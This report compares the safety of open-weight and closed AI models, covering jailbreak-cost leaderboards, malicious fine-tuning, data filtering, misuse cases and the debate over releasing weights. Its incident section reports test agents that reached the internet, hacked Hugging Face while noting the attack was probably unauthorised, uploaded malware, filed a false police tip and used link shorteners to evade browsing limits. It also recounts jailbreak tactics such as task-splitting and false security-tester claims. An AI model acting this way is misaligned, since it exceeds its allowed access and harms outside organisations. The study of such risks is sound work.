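These results can't separate the effect of openness from the effects of country, filters and the effort each developer put into safety, so they don't show that open models are less safe because they are open. The open models that CAISI tested in 2026 were Chinese and the closed ones were American. CAISI also ran the closed models with the filters that the public gets and the open models with no added filters, which is a fair comparison of what users get.

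Closed models differ greatly in how well they resist jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four closed models by the nonprofit FAR.AI, which ran several hundred thousand prompts against them. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking, and estimated what finding one would cost an attacker using its tools. An attacker could find a jailbreak that worked in every field tested for $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5, and a universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times as much as for Grok.

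All four models are closed and American, so neither openness nor country can explain that difference. FAR.AI attributes the best results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. Its figures are for an attacker with little expertise. For some models, a skilled attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts got past GPT-5.5's elaborate safeguards with a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied.

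CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably more robust against hijacking than the other open models it tested, which included Kimi K2.6 and a DeepSeek V4 model. All three are open-weight Chinese models, so the difference presumably comes from how their developers trained them. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that American and Chinese models alike did well on standard safety tests, but that worst-case safety rates fell below 6% under attack.

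Among American open-weight models, gpt-oss is the most useful for separating the effects of openness from those of country of origin. OpenAI reported that it resisted known jailbreaks about as well as the company's closed o4-mini, but was worse at following an operator's instructions when a user's message conflicted with them. CAISI's 2025 evaluation also included gpt-oss as one of four US models. If the US models' 8% compliance rate under jailbreak is an average over all four, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, far below R1-0528's 94%. It would have reached 32% only if the other three complied with none.

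OpenAI's gpt-oss shows that a developer can train an open model to resist ordinary jailbreaks fairly well. But this is limited evidence from one model, and OpenAI had more experience with safety training than most developers of open models. Running the same tests on newer American open models, such as Amazon's Ergo, would help show whether gpt-oss is typical.

Turning off a closed model's filters helps isolate their effect, because the developer and the weights stay the same. CAISI's July capability tests ran the closed models without filters, leaving only their safety training. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview scored well above GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which they could not have done if that training had made them refuse most of the work. On this kind of task, closed models without filters behave much more like GLM-5.2, and their filters probably provide most of the protection.

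This limits what FAR.AI's comparison can show about open models. The layered defences that FAR.AI credits include refusal training, as well as filters and monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. An open developer could copy the training and publish filters, but couldn't make an attacker run them. More effort would therefore help an open developer much more against plain requests and hijacking than against a determined attacker. A company that deploys an agent wants to protect it from hijacking, so it has good reason to keep the filters on.

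Developers of open-weight models may also put less effort into safeguards. Refusal training is less valuable if users can remove it, and a company that doesn't run most copies of its model may get less of the blame for misuse. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. But Grok 4.5's results show that a closed developer can neglect safeguards too, so these incentives are at most part of the explanation.

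Openness most clearly affects whether a developer can fix a weakness after someone finds it. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI reported a jailbreak, although a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked. The developer of a closed model can make such a change for all its customers at once, while Z.ai and Moonshot can't update copies of their open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

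## Experiments on safeguards after the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer apply system-level safeguards to every copy or withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. AISI points out that this loss is permanent, because people can copy and share the files and run them on private machines.

Once the weights are public, the only remaining safeguards are what training put into the weights or kept out of them. AISI says people who hold the weights can often easily reverse refusal training, the usual safeguard of this kind. CAISI says people who host an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks. It therefore treats its refusal results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. It did not test altered copies.

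Removing a model's refusals may take some skill, but only one person has to do it. People have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, which others can download as easily as the originals.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If attackers can alter an open model, its developer should test altered versions before releasing it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, argue that developers had mostly measured how often the released version of a model refused, which is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could make it do. They tried to find the upper limit of what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning the model as an attacker would, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

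OpenAI assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. In its tests, OpenAI used its own best reinforcement learning methods. Further training brought gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% without lowering its general ability. OpenAI then trained versions to be as good as possible at biology or hacking, and kept them private.

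OpenAI mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, one of its closed models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the altered gpt-oss did no better than o3, it would probably be below that level too. For biology, OpenAI also compared it with three open models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) to see how much the release would add to what attackers already had.

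In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On another set of tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing. It was generally the best of the open models. Before the extra training, though, at least one other open model had matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most tests.

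The extra training barely helped with hacking. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model completed any of five simulated networks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early on promising approaches, which had little to do with hacking. Giving it more attempts would have been inefficient, since OpenAI estimated that it would need 367 tries at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them.

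OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance the frontier. It was evaluating its own model, which it wanted to release. The test worked against that interest in one way, because the rival open models got no malicious fine-tuning, which probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. But Wallace and colleagues also had fairly little training data and used simple agent software, so a real attacker might get more out of the model than they did.

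### How much of that reassurance is left

The study is still reassuring about gpt-oss, but much less so about the open models of late 2026. Its hacking result depended on gpt-oss being a poor agent, and developers have since put much of their effort into building better agents. In July, Kimi K3 completed a whole simulated attack, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported, and Kimi K3.1 Pro later performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's harder ranges. OpenAI used different ranges, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, these models can carry out long attacks as released, while gpt-oss could not even after OpenAI's specialists trained it for hacking.

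The finding that extra training on hacking tasks barely improves a model's hacking may also be out of date. If gpt-oss gained little because it couldn't manage long tasks, a model that can might gain more.

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level even if none of them is much better than the last. A developer that compares its model only with existing open models will miss this, because each release raises the baseline for the next one. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

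The government evaluations of 2026 can't replace a new worst-case study. AISI says its July setup probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them, and CAISI left the trained safeguards in place. The leading models are harder to alter because of their size. Kimi K3.1 Pro has over twenty times as many parameters as gpt-oss, and just running it takes dozens of expensive chips. The hardware needed would stop most individuals, but probably not the well-funded attacker OpenAI had in mind.

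### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Another approach is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models from scratch, with and without certain biology texts. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter first searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. About 8% of the documents contained at least two such terms, and the strong version of the filter discarded them all. A weaker version used a small classifier during the last stage of training to restore some harmless documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

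The study tested the models on fairly harmless questions about related biology to avoid working with dangerous information. Multiple-choice tests can be misleading, since always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original question set, compared with 25% for random guessing. The study therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version that didn't show the choices together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably fall.

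The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models substantially resisted 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles also quickly weakened those safeguards, so a company could remove them by accident while adapting a model to its own work. The same training did not teach the filtered models the missing subject.

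This protection is modest in absolute terms. The 300 million tokens were about 0.06% of the original training data, and each attack took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $70 at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle would be getting good data. The dataset and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and a genuinely dangerous dataset would presumably require rarer expertise. Filtering may therefore protect better against novices than against a state or another group with its own experts.

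Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding a safeguard after pretraining helped, but no combination the researchers tried withstood an attacker who could both retrain the model and give it the relevant text. They point out that someone who can find such text could read it without a model's help. That is true of simple facts, but a strong reasoning model might also explain the text, combine it with other sources or work out why an experiment failed. The researchers couldn't test that with their small models, which had no training as assistants or agents.

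A training-data filter probably has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Half of the texts on a subject will still contain most of the important facts.

### Later work on filtering

The follow-up studies have improved the methods, but mostly on smaller models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents and tested models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in the larger models.

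In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training that suppressed medical knowledge while the model was still learning from general text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

These results suggest that scale may help the defender, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 1,500 times the size of Rathi and Radford's largest model. Large models also tend to learn new material from fewer examples, which could help an attacker.

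Filtering can also damage knowledge that the developer wants to keep. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) measured this damage by how much less computing an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model on a subject. Strict and weak filters both imposed a penalty of about 95% on biology, so the filtered models knew roughly as much biology as an unfiltered model trained with a twentieth of the computing. In medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the penalty was 67% with the strict filter and 7% with the weak one. The strict filter was the worse choice here, because it did far more damage to those subjects and removed hardly any more biology.

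The same study tested an alternative called SGTM, which concentrates the unwanted knowledge in certain weights so that the developer can delete them. SGTM imposed a penalty of 99% on biology, 38% on the neighbouring subjects and 5% on general knowledge. Both filters slightly improved general knowledge because general texts had replaced the biology texts.

### Moonshot's filter for hacking

Moonshot tried a similar idea on a far larger model, but for hacking instead of biology. According to Maier, the company noticed that its model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during post-training, and attributed this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept the general programming tasks.

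Moonshot also published a rare and useful comparison with an unfiltered build. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody knows how well Evo 2, an AI model of genomes, would have performed without its filter, so it is hard to say what that filter achieved.

In Moonshot's unpublished test, an agent gets a program's source code and a short hint, and has up to three attempts to build a working exploit for a recently disclosed flaw. Constantin gives these results:

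| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered build | 90.5% |

The unfiltered build scored 57 points higher than K3, and the filter lowered that score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the gain. The filter's effect is uncertain. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks solved out of 21 (7, 17, 18 and 19), so the test probably has 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. With 21, the filter's effect would be two tasks. Two equally good models would differ by at least two tasks about half the time if all the tasks were equally hard, and somewhat less often if they weren't.

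If the effect is real, an attacker could offset it by trying more times. Assuming independent attempts, the released model would need only five tries to exceed the unfiltered build's three-try score. An attacker could also use DeepSeek's model, which scored slightly higher than the released Kimi, so one developer's filter achieves little unless other developers do something similar.

Moonshot's filter probably also came later in training than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. K3.1 Pro and K3 share a base model, which had presumably already learned whatever its original data contained about security. If so, Moonshot withheld further material and practice but didn't remove that earlier knowledge. Someone with the weights might be able to supply the missing practice, and Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much effort that would take.

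Hacking may be harder to filter out of training data than biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts found in a small share of documents, but building an exploit also takes general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

K3.1 Pro's results on AISI's ranges show that the filter left a lot of hacking ability in place. AISI didn't test the unfiltered build, so the results don't show whether the filter reduced that ability.

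Moonshot told reporters that it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro meets this standard because it trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. The standard loosens whenever a closed developer releases a better model. It also does not account for differences in safeguards, which can make a weaker open model more useful to an attacker than a stronger closed one.

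### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety evaluations and hardening, and would restrict sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners, according to eWeek. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying weights.

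It is unclear what Z.ai did in those two weeks. eWeek's article, published four days after the launch, could describe only the plan. Later tests give little sign that any hardening lasted. Irregular saw no refusals in its hacking scenarios, and Anthropic got past the safeguards with simple techniques. But without tests of the model as it was before the delay, outsiders can't tell whether Z.ai improved it.

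Once the weights were public, Z.ai could no longer restrict those abilities to vetted partners unless it had removed them from the published version. The results on hacking tasks give no reason to think it removed much.

A delay can still help defenders prepare. At launch, Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. That is about nine per project, which is a lot for volunteer maintainers to fix in two weeks. A delay also gives the developer a last chance to cancel the release if it sees serious misuse on its own service. Moonshot waited about as long before publishing K3.1 Pro's weights, so Z.ai's reason for the delay was more unusual than its length.

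### Which protections survive a download

| Protection | Where it works | What happens after someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, monitoring, bans and vetted access | The service | They protect only copies whose host uses them |
| Repairs and withdrawal | The service | They can't reach existing private copies |
| Refusal training | The weights | It comes with every copy, but people can remove it |
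| Filtering before pretraining | The weights | It resisted a fair amount of retraining in small models, but fails if the user supplies the information |
| Filtering during later training | The weights | It may have slightly reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's exploit score; its resistance to retraining is unknown |
| Delaying release | The developer's schedule | It ends, though fixes made in the meantime still help |

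Filtering is the most promising of the protections built into the weights, but the evidence for it comes from small models tested mostly on factual questions. A stronger test would apply it to a large reasoning model that can search, use tools and correct its own mistakes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also lists two unsolved problems in the field: testing models under realistic tampering and monitoring how people use them after release.

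Moonshot could settle part of the question with fairly little work, because it already has filtered and unfiltered builds of the same model. An outside evaluator could test both on a larger set of exploit tasks, give them the same further training in a secure setting and test them again. If the filtered build quickly caught up with the unfiltered one, the filter would offer little protection against anyone able to retrain the model.

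## What actual use shows

The evidence on how many people use downloaded models, and what they do with them, comes from download counts, traffic records, surveys and incident reports. Laboratory experiments can show only what people could do with such a model.

### Downloads and derived models

Developers publish most open-weight models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models there. By March 2026, those models had 2.04 billion downloads, six times as many as a year earlier. Chinese models had 1.15 billion of them, including 942 million for Alibaba's Qwen family. American models had 723 million and European models 163 million.

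Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that Hugging Face counts these downloads by requests for certain files, including requests that only ask for information about a file. The totals are therefore not a count of people. An automated test that loads a model 50 times a day adds about 1,500 downloads in a month, and Lambert and Brand warn that tests and bots inflate the totals, especially for small models. But a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers may add only one download.

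Small models also account for most downloads. According to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's summer report, models with under a billion parameters had 83% of all-time downloads among models of known size. Those with over 100 billion, a group that includes Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had about 1%. Lambert and Brand count only models that write text, but models with under 10 billion parameters still make up about three quarters of the downloads they count. Download totals are therefore a very poor measure of how much people use the leading reasoning models.

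Companies' own figures can be much higher than independent ones. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba claimed over 3 billion downloads in six months and more than 300,000 models derived from Qwen. In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen's busiest month had 154 million downloads, and six months at that rate would total less than a billion. Alibaba may have counted other download sites and more kinds of model. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 derived models, about half of Alibaba's figure. The count had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). That growth fits the 180 to 210 new derived models a day that Hugging Face had measured earlier in the year.

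A derived model may be a version trained further for a new purpose or just a compressed copy of the original. Most derived models get little use. Of all models on Hugging Face, 85.6% have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total.

### Hosted traffic

For large models, traffic on hosting services is better evidence of use than downloads, because most people rent access to them. DeepSeek V3.2 had fewer downloads than Lambert and Brand would expect for a popular model of its size, yet DeepSeek led the open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. DeepSeek also overtook Google in number of requests that month.

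OpenRouter isn't typical of the market. Its customers want to switch between models, often to save money, and its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. Token counts also don't distinguish cheap work from expensive work. On Vercel, a platform for building websites and apps, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June, according to 龙 (2026), in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. The same article cites the bank UBS as saying that some companies send simple tasks to cheap models, many of them open, and keep the expensive closed ones for difficult work.

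In Mozilla's developer survey, half of respondents used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% only closed ones. Open models reached production less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points. Developers complained most about the cost of computing (27%), and only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

None of these sources covers people who run a model on their own computer. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls local and personal agents a "sort of dark matter" in the market for open models. Private use could be large, but nobody has a good way to measure it.

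### Misuse of open-weight models

Security researchers have identified open-weight models in a few cases, mostly because the malicious program itself contained the model's name or instructions.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG, which attackers had emailed to government officials. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. The malware sent task descriptions to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder and ran the commands it returned, which collected information about the computer and copied documents. The model's contribution was modest, since any competent programmer could have written the commands in advance, although generating them each time may help malware avoid detection. The attackers used a copy of Qwen hosted by Hugging Face, so they gave up the privacy they could have had by running the open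 weights themselves.

In 2025, the security company Cato Networks found criminals selling two chatbots under the name WormGPT. One was built on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and the other on xAI's closed model Grok, with instructions that overrode its refusals. In Cato's tests, the chatbots wrote phishing emails and scripts for stealing passwords.

In August 2025, the security company ESET announced a third case, PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware. The program used OpenAI's gpt-oss to write scripts that searched, copied and encrypted files. Researchers at New York University then said that it was their own prototype. PromptLock was not a crime and harmed nobody, but it shows that an open-weight reasoning model running locally can do this work.

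Attackers sometimes use an open model's name to spread malware. AI Shield Daily's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Delivers Infostealer Malware* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI project that stole passwords. The attack didn't require a model, only people willing to run files from the internet. The fake copy reached about 244,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, though the number of infected computers was probably much lower, given how the site counts downloads.

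### Misuse of closed models

The best-documented attacks involve closed models. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, including finding weaknesses, writing exploits and sorting stolen data. The attackers got Claude to help by splitting the job into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to be security testers.

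Hackers used a similar story to steal 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in TBPN Digest (2026). They told Claude they were taking part in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws. Claude refused at first but complied when they persisted. The theft reportedly affected 195 million taxpayer records, which is more than Mexico's population, so the figure can't be a count of victims. Anthropic banned the accounts after the theft and used the case to improve Claude's training.

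People can also get around the controls on who may use a closed model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview with nothing blocking dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned about it from an outside tip and cut off their access within 90 minutes.

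### Harm that nobody intended

In several incidents in 2026, closed models attacked real systems without anyone asking them to. The most serious began during tests at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of exploit-building tasks, with weaker safeguards than its public services have. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck on these tasks found a way onto the internet through an internal server for installing software, left messages for one another there, and searched for the answers.

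The search led the agents to Hugging Face. They used previously unknown flaws in the site and passwords that other people had exposed online to run their own code on dozens of its servers and copy some private data. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but carried on.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In one case, malware that Claude uploaded ran on 15 systems before it was removed, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly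 sealed tests* (2026). When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 and deliberately gave it internet access, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)).

The October report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers milder behaviour on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and that it notified every agency involved. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that one form was a false tip to the Philadelphia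 police about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

| Incident | Safeguards | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Reduced for testing | Hugging Face, the victim |
| Claude in four other organisations' systems | Hacking safeguards off | Anthropic, in later reviews; it found one incident from January only in August |
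| Mythos 5 in AISI's tests | Hacking safeguards off | AISI, the tester |
| Contractors using Mythos Preview | No blocking of biology requests | An outsider, who told Anthropic |

Most of these incidents happened during testing, so they aren't evidence that the public versions of closed models would do the same. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) concludes that the guardrails on its public services would have recognised the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. But the models' actions reached beyond the laboratory even though their weights were private, and the developers were often slow to notice. OpenAI staff saw an agent using the improvised message board in late May, but the company did not understand what was happening until seven weeks later.

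Once developers of closed models notice a problem, they can restrict the model and search records of its use. OpenAI isolated the research model's weights and delayed training runs. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as serious as the four. Nobody could run such a search on privately run copies of GLM-5.3.

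### Why the case counts are not comparable

A closed developer can read its own records and publish what it finds, but when someone misuses a model on a private machine, investigators usually see only the attack. These cases may therefore overstate closed models' share of the harm. Suppose criminals misused closed models 100 times and open models 500 times. If developers reported 20 of the closed cases and investigators identified five of the open ones, the published record would show 20 closed cases and 5 open ones, even though criminals misused open models five times as often.

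The Hugging Face breach shows how hard it can be for a victim to identify the model behind an attack. When the company disclosed the breach on 16 July, it had a log of more than 17,000 actions but couldn't tell whether the model was closed or open-weight. OpenAI traced the attack to its models on 20 July by examining its own systems. If the agents had been running on a criminal's copy of an open model, the model might never have been identified.

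Developers' reports have other biases. A company may want to publicise attacks it stopped and keep quiet about those it missed. More capable models also attract more ambitious attackers, and for most of this period the most capable models were closed.

The public record is good evidence that AI has already contributed to real break-ins and data theft, and that some of this involved closed models with their usual safeguards. Attackers have also put open-weight models into working malware, but none of the cases above ties a leading open-weight reasoning model to a break-in on the scale of those in Mexico or at Hugging Face. This is only slightly reassuring, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights had been public for just a month at the start of December, and Anthropic took seven months to find one of its own incidents despite having the transcripts.

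### Benefits

Hugging Face's response to the July attack is one of the clearest examples of an open-weight model helping defenders. Its security team first tried to use Claude Opus and Fable as agents to analyze the attackers' log, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, but the safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. Within hours, the agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys, which the company would have expected to take days (Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026)). The log and the credentials in it also never left the company's systems.

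Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, didn't measure whether an unfiltered closed model would have done better. Approved access to a model like Mythos might also have prevented the refusals, if the team had arranged it before the attack. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

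The same privacy can help anyone who handles medical, legal or commercial secrets, but only if they run the system well. In Mozilla's survey, 26% of developers named security, privacy or compliance as a difficulty with open models. Closed providers often supply compliance certificates and agreements not to keep customers' data, which a small company may find easier than securing its own servers. Control over data can matter for other reasons too, as it does for a New Zealand broadcaster that Mozilla describes. It builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. In East Africa, farmers use a model on their phones to diagnose cassava diseases without a phone signal. These models are much smaller and more specialised than reasoning models, so they show what local models in general can do.

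Some safety research is impossible without the weights. For example, researchers could measure how distillation from R1 weakened safety training because the models from before and after were both public. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied the numbers that 13 open-weight chat models compute internally as they process a request. In each model, they found a single pattern that largely controlled refusals. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Customers of a closed model can't see or change these numbers. The discovery helps explain why refusal training is so fragile, but it also gave people a cheap way to make "uncensored" models.

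## Arguments and rules on releasing weights

Open weights have helped both attackers and defenders, so much of the debate over releasing them is about how much a particular release adds to what people could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "marginal risk" for the extra risk that an open model creates compared with existing technology, closed models or some other reference point.

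### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the answer. When they checked seven studies of misuse against these steps, Kapoor and colleagues found that six were incomplete. Those six could still have been right about the danger, but they couldn't show by themselves that open models increased it.

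Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software vulnerabilities and considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce. For vulnerabilities, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. They also knew of no case in which criminals had used an open model to find vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 can now turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits, so the 2024 judgment on vulnerabilities needs to be reassessed.

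A made-up example shows how much the answer depends on circumstances. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into small clinics' networks. With older tools, 5% of the attempts succeed. A developer is about to publish a model that would raise this to 20%, or from 50 break-ins to 200. But if people can already download a model that gives an 18% success rate, the new one raises the total only from 180 to 200. Now suppose the clinics have improved their security enough to stop four fifths of these break-ins. Every total falls by 80%:

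| | Clinics unprepared | Clinics prepared |
|---|---|---|
| No similar model available | 150 more break-ins (50 to 200) | 30 more (10 to 40) |
| Similar model already available | 20 more (180 to 200) | 4 more (36 to 40) |

The same release therefore adds between 4 and 150 break-ins a year. A real analysis would also have to consider whether a better model attracts more attackers or makes each break-in worse.

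Analysts can also compare an open release with a closed release of the same model, but this requires knowing how well the closed model's safeguards work. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to attack at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus flagged nine. The hacker got past these by using milder wording and claiming to have permission. Open weights would have removed hardly any obstacles for this attacker, but they would remove more for someone facing the stronger safeguards of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

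### The case for release

In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter defending open weights. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), was signed by more than 230 companies and organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells chips to the people who run them, and Hugging Face distributes them.

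One of the letter's arguments is that outsiders can examine open models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards, while closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. Kapoor and colleagues agree that some safety research requires the weights, and add that studies are easier to repeat when a developer can't retire the model. But they point out that weights reveal little about the training data, and that access doesn't ensure that anyone will scrutinize the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The study that traced refusals to a single internal pattern supports both sides.

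The signatories also argue that open weights lower prices by increasing competition among developers, cloud companies and application makers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, objects that open models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in better models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that this misunderstands how markets create value. So far, closed developers have released models faster than ever, even with open rivals a few months behind. This is some evidence against Ball's claim, although nobody knows how much closed developers would have invested without that competition. Kapoor and colleagues expect open weights to increase competition in applications but not in chips, where a few suppliers dominate.

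Open weights can also make a company less dependent on its suppliers. In June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Neither Anthropic nor the government could have switched off an open-weight model that a customer was running on its own machines.

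Airbnb's use of Chinese models also shows how a company can keep control of its data. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the company runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on infrastructure in the United States. One of its assistants handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Airbnb told congressional investigators about this use, and their report says the company had not paid a Chinese developer.

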